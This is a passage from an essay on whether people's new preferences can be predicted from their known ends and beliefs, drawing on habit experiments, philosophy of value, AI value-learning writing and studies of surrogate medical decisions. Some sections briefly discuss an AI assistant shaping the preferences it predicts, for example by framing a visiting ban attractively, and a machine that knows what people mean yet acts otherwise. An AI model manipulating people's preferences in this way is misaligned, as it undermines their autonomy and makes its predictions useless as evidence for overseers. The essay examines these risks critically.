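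Two of the five attempts repeated the snack experiment. In the Amsterdam attempt, which had 51 participants, the one-day group pressed about 2,100 times on average during training and the three-day group about 11,400 times. After participants had eaten their fill of one snack, the one-day group pressed 1.1 times per second less for that snack than before and 0.31 times per second more for the other. The three-day group pressed 1.65 times per second less for the snack they had eaten and 0.26 less for the other. The difference between the snacks was about 1.4 presses per second in both groups, although the three-day group had practised more than five times as much.

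De Wit and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these failures. Participants in all five experiments made some responses for the devalued outcome, and longer training might have increased them. People may also form habits but override them when they have time to think.

Two later replications of the snack experiment also found no effect of extra practice, but most of their participants had barely changed their pressing. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. Someone full of chocolate may want more for later, and participants didn't have to eat it immediately. In a new version with 107 students, the rewards were pictures of gold bars and diamonds that stood for money, and after training one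 of the two began to cost money instead. This time 71 students clearly changed their behaviour (40 of the 52 with extra practice and 31 of the 55 without). The others rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than these students did, so some may have misunderstood the new rule. Similarly, Miriam might get a useless flu shot to earn a bonus rather than out of habit.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report the same difficulty with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. Habits do appear when people have to respond very quickly. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, describe an experiment in which participants practised a set of responses for days and then had to replace some of them. Longer practice led to more of the old responses,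 but only when participants had little time to prepare. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports one recent success with outcome devaluation, using a mobile game that people played in their daily lives. Longer training produced habits, but the more engaged players, who had practised more, were more likely to adjust when the outcome lost its value.

So the prediction holds up fairly well for people who know that an action has lost its point and have a moment to think. But these experiments mostly involve key presses that people practised for a few days, so they are weak evidence about something a person has done for thirty years.

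### When the want outlives its purpose

John Stuart Mill gave the classic counterexample in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it buys. On the layered account, then, someone who loses interest in what money buys should also lose interest in money. Mill observed that people often want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and that this desire can grow while their other desires fade. He concluded that money had become part of what they meant by happiness, and he thought that power, fame and virtue could become part of it too.

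Mill was describing people he thought his readers would recognize, and some of them may have had ordinary reasons for hoarding money. An old man who no longer wants a carriage may still fear a long illness, and money protects him against expenses he can't foresee. The layered account fails only for a miser who would keep hoarding even if he were sure he would never need the money.

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought such cases were typical of adults. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it now that he is a wealthy banker. He also describes a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even though careful work no longer brings him security or praise and may lose him money. If wages were the only reason for either habit, the layered account would predict that the banker would stop longing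 for the sea and the craftsman would do sloppier work. Allport proposed *functional autonomy*, the view that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them.

The sailor's love of the sea may have developed out of his need for wages, in which case it might not have existed until years later. Alternatively, the job may have introduced him to something he enjoyed from his first voyage. An observer could then have discovered this while he was still poor by asking whether he would sail without pay.

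Christopher Hsee and colleagues tested a related effect in *Medium Maximization* (2003). Some participants chose between a short task that earned vanilla ice cream and a slightly longer one that earned pistachio. Most preferred vanilla and chose the short task. Other participants had the same choice, except that the short task earned 60 points, which they could exchange only for vanilla, and the long one earned 100 points, which they could exchange only for pistachio. The points changed neither the work nor the ice cream, so on the layered account, they should have made no difference. But many more people chose the long task when it earned more points, and so ended up with a flavour that most people liked less.

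The participants may have relied on a rule of thumb that failed here, since more points usually do buy something better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they had come to value points for their own sake. To test that, one would have to see whether they kept collecting points after they could no longer exchange them. But the experiment is evidence against assuming that people always consider what a means will get them before they choose, since they may instead pick the option that offers more of the means.

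Defenders of the layered account can respond to the miser and the sailor by adding the surviving want to the list of ends and noting where it came from. Suppose Ruth visits her father at the care home every Sunday. His pleasure is worth 8 to her and the journey is worth −3, so the visit is worth 5. After he dies, a visit would be worth −3, and the observer predicts that she will stay at home. But if she has also come to value the visits at 4 for their own sake, they were worth 9 while he was alive and are still worth 1 now, so she keeps going and chats with the other residents.

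After seeing a few of these visits, the observer can add the 4 points to her record and predict well again. For example, Ruth would probably oppose a rule that only relatives may visit. The response preserves the calculation from ends to means, but it can't correct the first prediction after her father's death, because her earlier visits fitted both explanations. Neither Mill nor Allport gives a rule for telling in advance which means will become ends, and many people drop a chore as soon as it stops being useful. An observer can at best give each long-standing means some chance of outlasting its original purpose.

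### Do the ends come first?

The philosopher John Dewey objected to treating ends as the fixed starting point of practical reasoning. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarizes his view that goals emerge while people act, rather than being chosen in advance, and that they are provisional "ends-in-view" that people adjust in response to what happens.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey discusses Charles Lamb's comic tale about the origin of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover that the meat is delicious, and people start burning down houses whenever they want pork. For Dewey, the story shows how absurd it is to value an end without regard to the means of reaching it. De Font-Reaulx's approach can account for at least this point. If roast pork is worth 5 to the villagers and a house is worth 1,000, burning down a house to get pork has a total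 value of −995.

Dewey's view is more of a problem when pursuing an end changes how much a person values it. Suppose a student sets out to become a concert pianist. She finds practicing lonely, starts teaching to pay the rent, and after two years cares more about her pupils than about performing. An observer who had listed "becoming a concert pianist" among her ends would mispredict which job she takes.

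Some of these changes are changes of belief. If the student wanted to perform because she expected to enjoy a performer's life, she has learned that she was wrong about it, and the layered account predicts that she will give up performing. The observer's mistake was to list performing as an end when it was a means. But she may never have cared about teaching, or about anything that teaching serves, until she met her pupils. In that case, no list of her earlier ends would have predicted the change. An observer can still use her present ends to predict what she will want this month, but the predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, especially if she is about to try something new.

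Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questions whether any values are terminal. He imagines someone dividing genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism to reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which are the payload that reproduction passes on. The genes for chlorophyll have no special status. They evolved early, and so many later genes depend on them that replacing them would be very difficult. Treating them as terminal would still produce correct predictions, since other plant genes tend to evolve in ways that help pass them on.

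Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child begins with some early values and finds strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become goals, which need their own strategies. He would describe a person's goals by which ones have power over others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling some of them terminal. According to the Alignment Forum's reference page *Terminal Value*, nobody knows whether people have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

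Critics of the comparison point out that many people work at a job for years without growing to love it, and that people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, with no earlier goal behind it. They add that wants differ in how they respond to beliefs, however those wants arose. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn it isn't healthy, while someone who likes the taste will carry on.

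Ngo's comparison also suggests that treating a value as terminal can be good enough for prediction. This works for the chlorophyll genes as long as plants keep them, and for Ruth's devotion to her father as long as she keeps it. But the comparison undermines the assumption that each value is either permanently an end or merely a means. An observer could instead estimate how likely each want is to survive the loss of the things that now support it. Ruth's Sunday visits, for example, might be supported by her father's pleasure, the company of the residents, and her idea of herself as a good daughter.

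### When an end turns into a means

Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a change in the opposite direction, in which a person comes to see several old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for maximizing welfare. Someone might start out valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it improves people's lives, and begin to lie when it seems useful. An observer with an accurate record of their old values would confidently but wrongly predict that they would tell the truth in those cases.

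Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and *conservatism*, by which he means preserving the values one already has. He thinks the urge to simplify is strongest in morality and weak in most other areas. People rarely try to derive their taste in food from a single principle, for instance. He also describes values that narrow, as when someone who wanted a successful career comes to care mainly about one particular ambition.

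A commenter on the essay asked why anyone would accept such an exchange, since a person who cares about three things has no reason to replace them with a fourth just because it summarizes them. The commenter imagines an agent who loves Alice and Bob and starts to plan on a larger scale. The agent may find it convenient to promote the whole economy, but only as a means to helping Alice and Bob. If it comes to care about the economy for its own sake, the commenter thinks it has lost track of which value was the means, as people often do.

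Ngo agrees that this is probably part of the explanation, but he thinks the older values are often too vague to preserve as they are. People who reject killing may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but condemn pushing someone onto the tracks to stop it. They may also believe that whether one uses a lever or one's own hands makes no moral difference. These beliefs give no consistent answer to a new case, whereas a simpler principle would give one.

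Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative. If it is right, predictions about everyday matters, such as whether somebody wants the pharmacy to stay open, are fairly reliable, but less so for unfamiliar moral dilemmas, which are what prompt people to revise their principles. An observer might anticipate some revisions by learning how much a person minds being inconsistent, but would still have to guess which principle the person will adopt.

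### Values as estimates

The difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning poses another challenge. De Font-Reaulx identifies a person's ends with immediate rewards. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) instead identifies human values with the value function, which also counts the rewards expected to follow. Sotala proposes that a value is a concept that sums up situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the good or bad feeling attached to the concept encodes the brain's value function.

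Sotala uses fear to show how such feelings can spread. Someone afraid of snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, then become anxious whenever someone might suggest one. The anxiety passes from the feared thing to whatever tends to come before it, much as a learning program passes value back from a reward to the states that lead to it. If values work this way, people do treat some means as ends. An algorithm that concluded that Miriam values vaccination for its own sake might then be right, because years of healthy winters could have made her feel good about the shot itself.

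Sotala allows that some concepts keep their appeal after the original source of reward has gone, while others lose it. But the proposal doesn't explain which concepts will keep their appeal, and Sotala acknowledges that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. It therefore doesn't help an observer predict whether Ruth will keep visiting the care home.

In his later doctoral dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx offers a way to let ends change while keeping the calculation. He argues that rational agents treat value as a quantity that exists independently of them, like weight, and estimate it from evidence rather than determine it. Rewards are an important source of that evidence. In this view, r(o) is a person's current estimate of what an outcome is worth for its own sake, which they can revise with experience.

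Suppose Miriam's brother takes up the cello, expecting each lesson to be worth 10 to him. The first two turn out to be worth 2 and 3. If he gives his original expectation as much weight as one lesson, his new estimate is (10 + 2 + 3) / 3, or 5. If he gives it as much weight as eight lessons, it is (80 + 2 + 3) / 10, or 8.5. He could spend the same hour swimming, which he values at 6, so he will switch to swimming if his estimate is 5 and book another lesson if it is 8.5.

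So a change of ends need not make a person unpredictable, because it may follow from what they have experienced, just as a change of means follows from what they have learned. But the observer now has to know how much the brother expected to like the cello and how sure he was, and has to keep track of how the lessons went. The approach also describes rational agents, and real people may revise their estimates too slowly or not at all. Mill's miser, for example, may have raised his estimate of money's worth for forty years and not lowered it since.

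### Preferences that change in the asking

The objections so far concern changes over months or years, but Kanwal and Tran are concerned with changes that an AI system can cause in a single conversation. They base their argument on earlier research in psychology, economics and other fields, and report no new experiment. From that research they distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, goals that people choose means to achieve, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, and all of them change.

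Some preferences change without new information. People plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it becomes available immediately. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the two descriptions are equivalent. They can also express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

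These findings are a problem for the layered account, which predicts that a person whose ends and beliefs stay the same will have the same preference however the question is worded. If Ruth favours the care home's ban on visits when she hears that 92% of residents will stay well, but opposes it when she hears that 8% will catch the flu, nothing in her ends or her beliefs about the facts explains the difference. To predict her preference, the observer would also need to know how the question will be worded.

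Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as part of a changing situation. At each moment, the situation consists of the state of the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. The next state of all three depends on their current state, what the AI system does and how it presents information. They argue that an alignment method that only tries to satisfy preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by changing what they want.

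The layered account does better where people already have firm preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that choosing an option can make a person like it more, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If framing works similarly, an observer can be fairly confident that Miriam would rather not have the flu, however the question is worded, but should be much less confident about whether she prefers a 4-point lunch to a 3-point guarantee about her pharmacy.

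Kanwal and Tran's own proposal also relies on the distinction between means and ends. In one example, a person tries to earn more money to support their family, but the extra work starts to undermine that commitment. Kanwal and Tran suggest changing the income goal so that it serves the family again, which makes sense only if the person wants the income for the family's sake.

An assistant that helps to form the preferences it predicts is also harder to test. If it predicts that Ruth will favour the ban and then describes the ban to her in the most attractive terms, her agreement is poor evidence that it understood her. In a fair test, someone else would ask for her view, in words the assistant did not help to choose.

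## Preferences that the known ends leave undecided

Suppose an observer has a correct list of Miriam's ends, knows what she believes, and has no reason to expect either to change soon. The observer can then easily predict some of her preferences, including some about events that have never happened, but even a correct list isn't enough to predict others.

### When every end points the same way

De Font-Reaulx's best example is an unprecedented catastrophe. Nobody has had a chance to show how they feel about one, but people can reliably predict that others would want to prevent it, because it would damage so much that those others already care about.

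Suppose a new industrial process might poison the groundwater of a whole continent. Miriam has never heard of it. As before, the observer adds up the expected changes to her ends, here called d₁, d₂ and so on, with each multiplied by a weight w for how much she cares about that end:

V(o) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The poisoning would harm Miriam's health and her daughter's, and it would end the school concerts. Every d is negative and every w is positive, so the observer can tell that the total is negative without knowing the weights. Even an incomplete list of ends would be enough, because the poisoning would probably damage the missing ones too.

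Knowing the purpose of a task can also rule out strange ways of doing it. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, can understand "throw the ring into the fires of Mount Doom" without being told, for example, not to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. On the layered account, this is because Frodo knows that the purpose of the errand is to destroy the ring, which his fireplace wouldn't do.

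De Font-Reaulx calls the catastrophe argument good news for long-term AI safety, and he seems to be right about outcomes that are bad in every respect, though there are a few exceptions, such as a believer who expects the end of the world to bring salvation. But the argument gives only the sign of V, and most decisions about catastrophes also depend on its size. Suppose a tax that costs Miriam 20 would cut the yearly risk of poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the poisoning is worth −10,000 to her, the reduction is worth 5 and she will oppose the tax. If it is worth −100,000, the reduction is worth 50 and she will support it. An observer who knew only that she would hate the poisoning couldn't predict whether she would support the tax.

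### An outcome of a new kind

De Font-Reaulx's formula takes an outcome's terminal value, r(o), as given. Reasoning from ends to means can't supply r(o), because it yields only instrumental values. So if a person might value a new outcome for its own sake, the observer faces the value generalization problem again, this time about that person's ends.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described such an outcome in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they chose in advance. A person inside would be floating in a tank with electrodes in the brain, but would believe they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. He thought that people want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them, and want to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank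 is not.

Suppose a novelist named Clara finishes one book a year, which is worth 10 to her. Some of that is the pleasure of writing it, p, and the rest is the achievement, a, so p + a = 10. The machine would give her the pleasure of writing three books a year, though she would write none. If nothing else matters to her, she should get in if 3p is more than 10. If p is 7, the machine is worth 21 a year and she accepts, but if p is 2, it is worth 6 and she refuses. The observer can't tell from her career so far which case is hers, because the pleasure and the achievement have always come together.

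Other parts of her life might help. If she once returned a prize because a colleague had done the work, achievement probably matters to her apart from the pleasure of praise. But she may also be horrified by the thought of a life among friends who don't exist, and nothing in her past would have revealed that. The observer would have to guess from similar things she dislikes, such as people lying to her, or from how other people react to the machine. Guessing from other people's reactions uses the kind of population data that de Font-Reaulx hoped to do without in unprecedented cases.

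A preference for simple explanations could make the guess worse. *Value systematization* compares the way people simplify their values to "grokking", in which a neural network comes to rely on a simple solution that also works on new examples. "Clara values pleasure" is simpler than "Clara values pleasure, achievement and real friends" and fits her career just as well. If Nozick is right about most people, the simpler theory makes the wrong prediction here.

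A refusal is also hard to interpret. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. Many said they would stay. People may therefore be reluctant to enter partly because they are attached to the life they already have. An observer who saw Clara refuse the machine and concluded that she valued reality above almost everything else might wrongly predict that she would leave if she learned she was already inside one.

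Clara might be horrified by the machine from outside, but once inside she would be delighted with her novels. De Font-Reaulx defines value as how a person would judge an outcome on encountering it, but this definition doesn't specify which of the two judgements counts. To predict whether she will get in, the observer needs her judgement from outside.

### When known ends conflict

An observer can know every end that an outcome affects and still not know how a person would trade them off. Suppose Miriam values both her health and her privacy. She once let a pharmacy's app track her movements for a day because it cut her flu risk by three percentage points. She turned down another app that would have cut the risk by one point but tracked her for 30 days. Her city now proposes to track everyone for 100 days to contain a new illness. Catching it would be worth −500 to her, and she thinks the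 plan would cut her risk by ten points, so the protection is worth 50 to her.

The table compares two possible costs of a day's tracking.

| Offer | Worth of the protection | Cost at 0.1 per day | Cost at 1 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day of tracking | 3 | 0.1 (accepts) | 1 (accepts) |
| 30 days of tracking | 1 | 3 (refuses) | 30 (refuses) |
| 100 days of tracking | 50 | 10 (accepts) | 100 (refuses) |

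Both figures for how much Miriam minds a day of tracking fit everything she has done, as would any figure between about 0.03 and 3. But one implies that she will support the city's plan and the other that she will oppose it. Her choice depends on whether the true figure is above or below 0.5. The observer could find out by asking whether she would accept 10 days of tracking to cut her flu risk by five points, since she would accept only if the figure was below 0.5.

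*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* suggests that a person's many values may depend on a small number of underlying dimensions, in which case an observer might need to ask relatively few such questions. If there were about ten dimensions, predictions should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons between pairs of options and more slowly after that. The paper proposes this as a test and does not report it as a finding. A positive result would help de Font-Reaulx's case, because an observer could learn the main trade-offs in an afternoon.

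Answers about small stakes would still leave open whether the same trade-offs hold when much more is at stake. Suppose Miriam's answers show that each day of tracking counts against the plan by exactly 0.1, for any period up to 30 days. The observer might expect 100 days to count against it by 10. But a whole winter of tracking might make her feel like a prisoner. If each day after the first 30 counts against the plan by 1, the total is 3 + 70 = 73, and she will oppose it. More questions about short periods would not reveal this.

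Miriam may also not have decided yet how she would make the trade-off at these stakes. Armstrong thinks people don't yet know what their preferences will be in future environments and will work them out when the time comes. If that is true of Miriam, the observer has no existing preference to discover and has to predict how she will make up her mind, which could depend on whom she talks to first. Her known ends would still rule out some answers, such as supporting a plan that both tracks her and makes her ill.

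### When the terms no longer fit

So far the observer could tell whether an outcome involved health, privacy or pleasure. *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that most descriptive labels, such as "happiness" and "human being", stand for collections of features that usually occur together. If some of these features occur without the others, it may be unclear whether the label still applies.

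In a follow-up to his post, with the same title, Armstrong (2026) uses smiling as an example. People who smile usually feel happy, say that they are happy, and have certain hormones and changes in the brain. A machine that learned to promote smiling would need to work out which of these things people care about. He described a simpler version in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In that version, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" on them, and pictures of people who aren't smiling have the word "sad". A program could sort these pictures perfectly by the faces or by the words, but the two methods would give different answers for a smiling face with "sad" written on it.

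The same can happen with Miriam's ends. Suppose the observer's list includes her daughter's happiness, and a new drug would make the daughter smile and say she is happy while dulling most of her feelings. The observer can't tell from the list whether this counts as happiness. Armstrong suggests treating it as a warning sign when a goal suddenly becomes very easy to achieve. That should make the observer suspect that the drug produces only the usual signs of happiness, and that Miriam would not want it.

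Armstrong thinks values are harder to extend to new situations than factual concepts are. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. But a machine meant to prevent suffering can't discard the concept of suffering when it finds a better description of the world. He adds that unlimited observation could in principle settle the factual questions, but that extending values involves moral choices. This second point applies less to prediction, because Miriam's opinion of the drug will be a fact that the observer can check once she hears about it, even though what she ought to think may be a moral question.

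In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a more basic difficulty. People mostly value things that they infer and can't directly observe. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. But these things are parts of their own models of the world, and some may not exist. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts.

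Suppose Ruth keeps her late mother's bedroom exactly as it was because she thinks that clearing it would upset her mother's spirit. A lodger offers to rent the room. Using Ruth's own beliefs, an observer can easily predict that she will refuse. But the observer may want to know what she would do if she stopped believing in spirits. She might rent out the room with relief, or she might keep it as it is, having realized that what she cared about was respect for her mother. The entry "my mother's spirit is at peace" in the list doesn't determine which she would do.

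Wentworth also shows why asking people to judge outcomes may not reveal their values. Suppose a machine shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person ranks that world as high as the others unless the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, so the machine may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. The same problem applies to De Font-Reaulx's definition, because nobody ever encounters a whole outcome. People judge the parts they notice or are told about.

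One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that advanced AI would have this difficulty, since it would probably know what people mean by their words and what they would want the words to refer to if their concepts were clearer. Wentworth replied that a machine could know this and still do something else. His reply matters for safety, but to predict Ruth's preferences, a machine needs only the knowledge. Another commenter wasn't convinced that a machine would have that knowledge, since its concept of a fusion generator, for example, might leave out safety features that people take for granted.

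Wentworth was also a judge in the contest that de Font-Reaulx entered in 2023. The entry won $5,000, one of seven final prizes among 118 submissions. In his published comment, Wentworth took its main idea to be representing the layers of terminal and instrumental values the way a Bayes net represents probabilities. A Bayes net shows which facts depend directly on which others, which is often more useful than a list of probabilities for every combination. Wentworth called the idea interesting and new to him but found little technical development of it. De Font-Reaulx had himself written that his ideas did not yet provide a solution that could be put into practice. A reader of the results pointed to earlier work by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham on a similar network for values.

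In the case of Ruth's spare room, a network like this would show that her refusal depends on a belief in spirits. The observer would then know that losing this belief could change her answer, but not what she would come to care about instead.

### Wanting something because of a false belief

Some mistaken beliefs affect only a person's means, not their ends, as with de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who thinks that smoking is nearly harmless. Suppose the enjoyment of smoking is worth 10 to Omar and a serious illness would be worth −200. He thinks smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, so its total value to him is 10 − 2 = +8. If it really raises the risk by 25 points (an invented figure), its total value to him, given the same ends, is 10 − 50 = −40.

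The observer now predicts that Omar will want a cigarette this afternoon, and that he would want to stop smoking if he learned the truth. These predictions don't conflict, because they are about different circumstances. The observer could test the second by giving Omar the facts, although an addicted smoker may keep smoking even after he wants to stop. An assistant that acts for Omar, however, has to decide which preference to serve.

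On this question, de Font-Reaulx refers to two philosophers who give weight to what people would want if they weren't mistaken. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he believes he does. Anyone who knew about the mistake could predict that he will reach for the bottle and also see that drinking from it wouldn't get him what he wants.

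Peter Railton developed a similar idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear fluids. He asks the question this way because the two versions have different needs. For example, a fully informed Lonnie would not need a doctor's advice, but he would want the actual Lonnie to get some.

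The case for serving the informed preference is that it uses the person's own ends. An assistant that kept Omar away from cigarettes would not be imposing its own view that health matters more than pleasure, since Omar already gives illness a value of −200. One objection is that he has a right to make his own decisions, including bad ones. The calculation can represent part of this. Suppose he gives having his cigarettes hidden a value of −60. Stopping is worth 40 to him given the facts, so hiding the cigarettes would total −20, while simply telling him the facts would be worth the full 40 if he then stopped. But many defenders of autonomy would say that the assistant shouldn't hide the cigarettes even if he minded only at −5, because his right to decide doesn't depend on how strongly he feels about it.

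In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Omar's case is more like the second case, since one more cigarette before he hears the facts will do him little harm. Armstrong gives a modern example of the first case. A parent whose child was about to die would want an assistant to say "do this or your child dies; no time to explain". But the parent would not want the assistant to have created the emergency, or to have let it develop when the assistant could have stopped it earlier.

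It is also unclear how much information to suppose a person has. Armstrong notes that a list of future atoms' exact expected positions might be accurate but would mean nothing to them. Somebody has to put the facts into familiar terms and choose which to include, for example whether to mention insect suffering. Armstrong thinks this becomes harder as situations become less familiar.

The prediction can reverse depending on which false beliefs the observer corrects. Suppose Omar has an undiagnosed disease that will kill him within three months, before smoking can do him any further harm. Correcting only his belief about tobacco gives smoking a value of −40, but correcting both beliefs gives it a value of +10. An assistant acting on the first value would take away his cigarettes, while one acting on the second would help him smoke. If the assistant told him about the disease, the news might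 also change what he wants for its own sake, and the prediction would then rest on ends he no longer has.

The assistant could also be wrong about the facts. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a machine should therefore start from the person's own beliefs and the ways of revising them that the person would endorse. If the machine thought the moon was made of blue cheese, it might make plans that the person had good reason to reject, even if it understood their ends perfectly. The commenter thinks starting from the person's beliefs has little downside when the machine's evidence is good, because a person who trusts that evidence would adopt the machine's conclusions. On this view, an assistant that knows more than Omar about tobacco should show him the evidence. He will want to stop if he finds it convincing, but if he doesn't, the assistant shouldn't treat its own conclusion as what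 he would want.

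## How well known values predict new preferences

De Font-Reaulx argues that an observer can learn enough about a person to predict new preferences, mainly because people already do this for each other. Hospitals depend on this ability when a patient can't make decisions. Most US states then direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. To test how well surrogates do this, researchers ask patients what they would want in a hypothetical illness and separately ask the surrogates to guess the answers.

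### Relatives and the majority answer

A typical question describes a stroke that has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and asks whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops. A 2006 review combined 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that the surrogates guessed the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

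Judging that figure requires knowing how often a stranger would be right. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. Where a scenario gave no percentages, they based the prediction on whether it described the patient's prospects positively or negatively. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

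*Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (Smucker, Houts and colleagues, 2000) reports a similar result from 401 patients, who considered four treatments in nine illnesses. Predicting the most common preference for every patient worked as well as asking the surrogate each patient had chosen.

This weakens the argument from everyday prediction. A husband or daughter knows a great deal about the patient, yet on average they predicted no better than a rule that treats all patients alike. But the rule also uses simple means-end reasoning. It gives a breathing machine no value of its own, and predicts whether people will want one based on the state it is likely to leave them in. Like the prediction about Macron's cousin and the scorpion, it works because most people share the end. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be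 kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be right about them, but it can't identify the people who would want to be kept alive.

A surrogate can also score high while knowing little about the particular patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatments for an acute stroke, and the surrogates agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time. The right-hand column below, calculated here from the published counts, gives the score for always guessing the patients' most common answer.

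| Choice offered | Surrogates correct | Always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A place in a standard randomized trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The researchers also report *kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

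When the choice was between the drug and no treatment, 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the surrogates said yes to the drug. A patient and a surrogate paired at random would therefore agree about 95.1% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). The actual agreement of 96% gives a kappa of only 0.18. That was the highest kappa in the four scenarios, and the lowest was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

People seem to know less about their partner's wishes than they think. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they gave their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for 5.1 of 11 wishes about the last months of life, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. They did better at judging whether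 a wish was broadly important to their partner, getting 8.6 of 11 right. People who felt confident were more accurate than those who didn't.

The survey also asked about three medical decisions, and partners predicted an average of 1.9 of them correctly. In the same sample, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging measures if recovery was unlikely, 63.3% wanted resuscitation in their current health, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. Someone who gave the majority answer every time would average about 2.17 (0.946 + 0.633 + 0.591). The comparison is slightly unfair to the partners, who could answer "don't know" and earned no point for it.

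### Does knowing the patient's values help?

Relatives may predict poorly because they misunderstand what the patient values. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) tested whether telling them helps, in a randomized trial with 401 patients aged 65 or older and their surrogates. Some surrogates predicted the patient's wishes without help. Others first read a form on which the patient had described either wishes for particular scenarios or more general values, and some of these pairs also discussed the form. None of the four kinds of help significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment, although discussion made surrogates feel they understood the patient better in pairs where the patient had never completed such a form before.

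Of the evidence here, the trial comes closest to directly testing how much knowing someone's values improves predictions, and the result is discouraging. But reading the patient's wishes for particular scenarios didn't measurably help surrogates either, so they may have made poor use of whatever they read. If so, the failure of the values form is only weak evidence about how useful values are. A list of values also omits the patient's beliefs about which treatments would serve them. For example, a patient who writes that independence matters to her hasn't said whether she thinks a month on a breathing machine would restore it.

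Other studies have had mixed results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on patients who had dementia or faced the prospect of it, and found a median surrogate accuracy of 71%. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values guessed better than those who hadn't. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, surrogates were less often unsure when the patient had discussed such matters with someone, but no kind of planning made them less likely to be wrong.

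The review contains some support for the view that errors about ends lead to errors about means. In Whitlatch's 2009 study of 267 pairs, surrogates significantly underestimated how important 16 of 24 values were to the patient. In Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, surrogates were less accurate when the two members of the pair rated quality of life differently. The layered account predicts this, because a daughter who thinks her father would find life with severe dementia unbearable will expect him to refuse treatments that prolong it.

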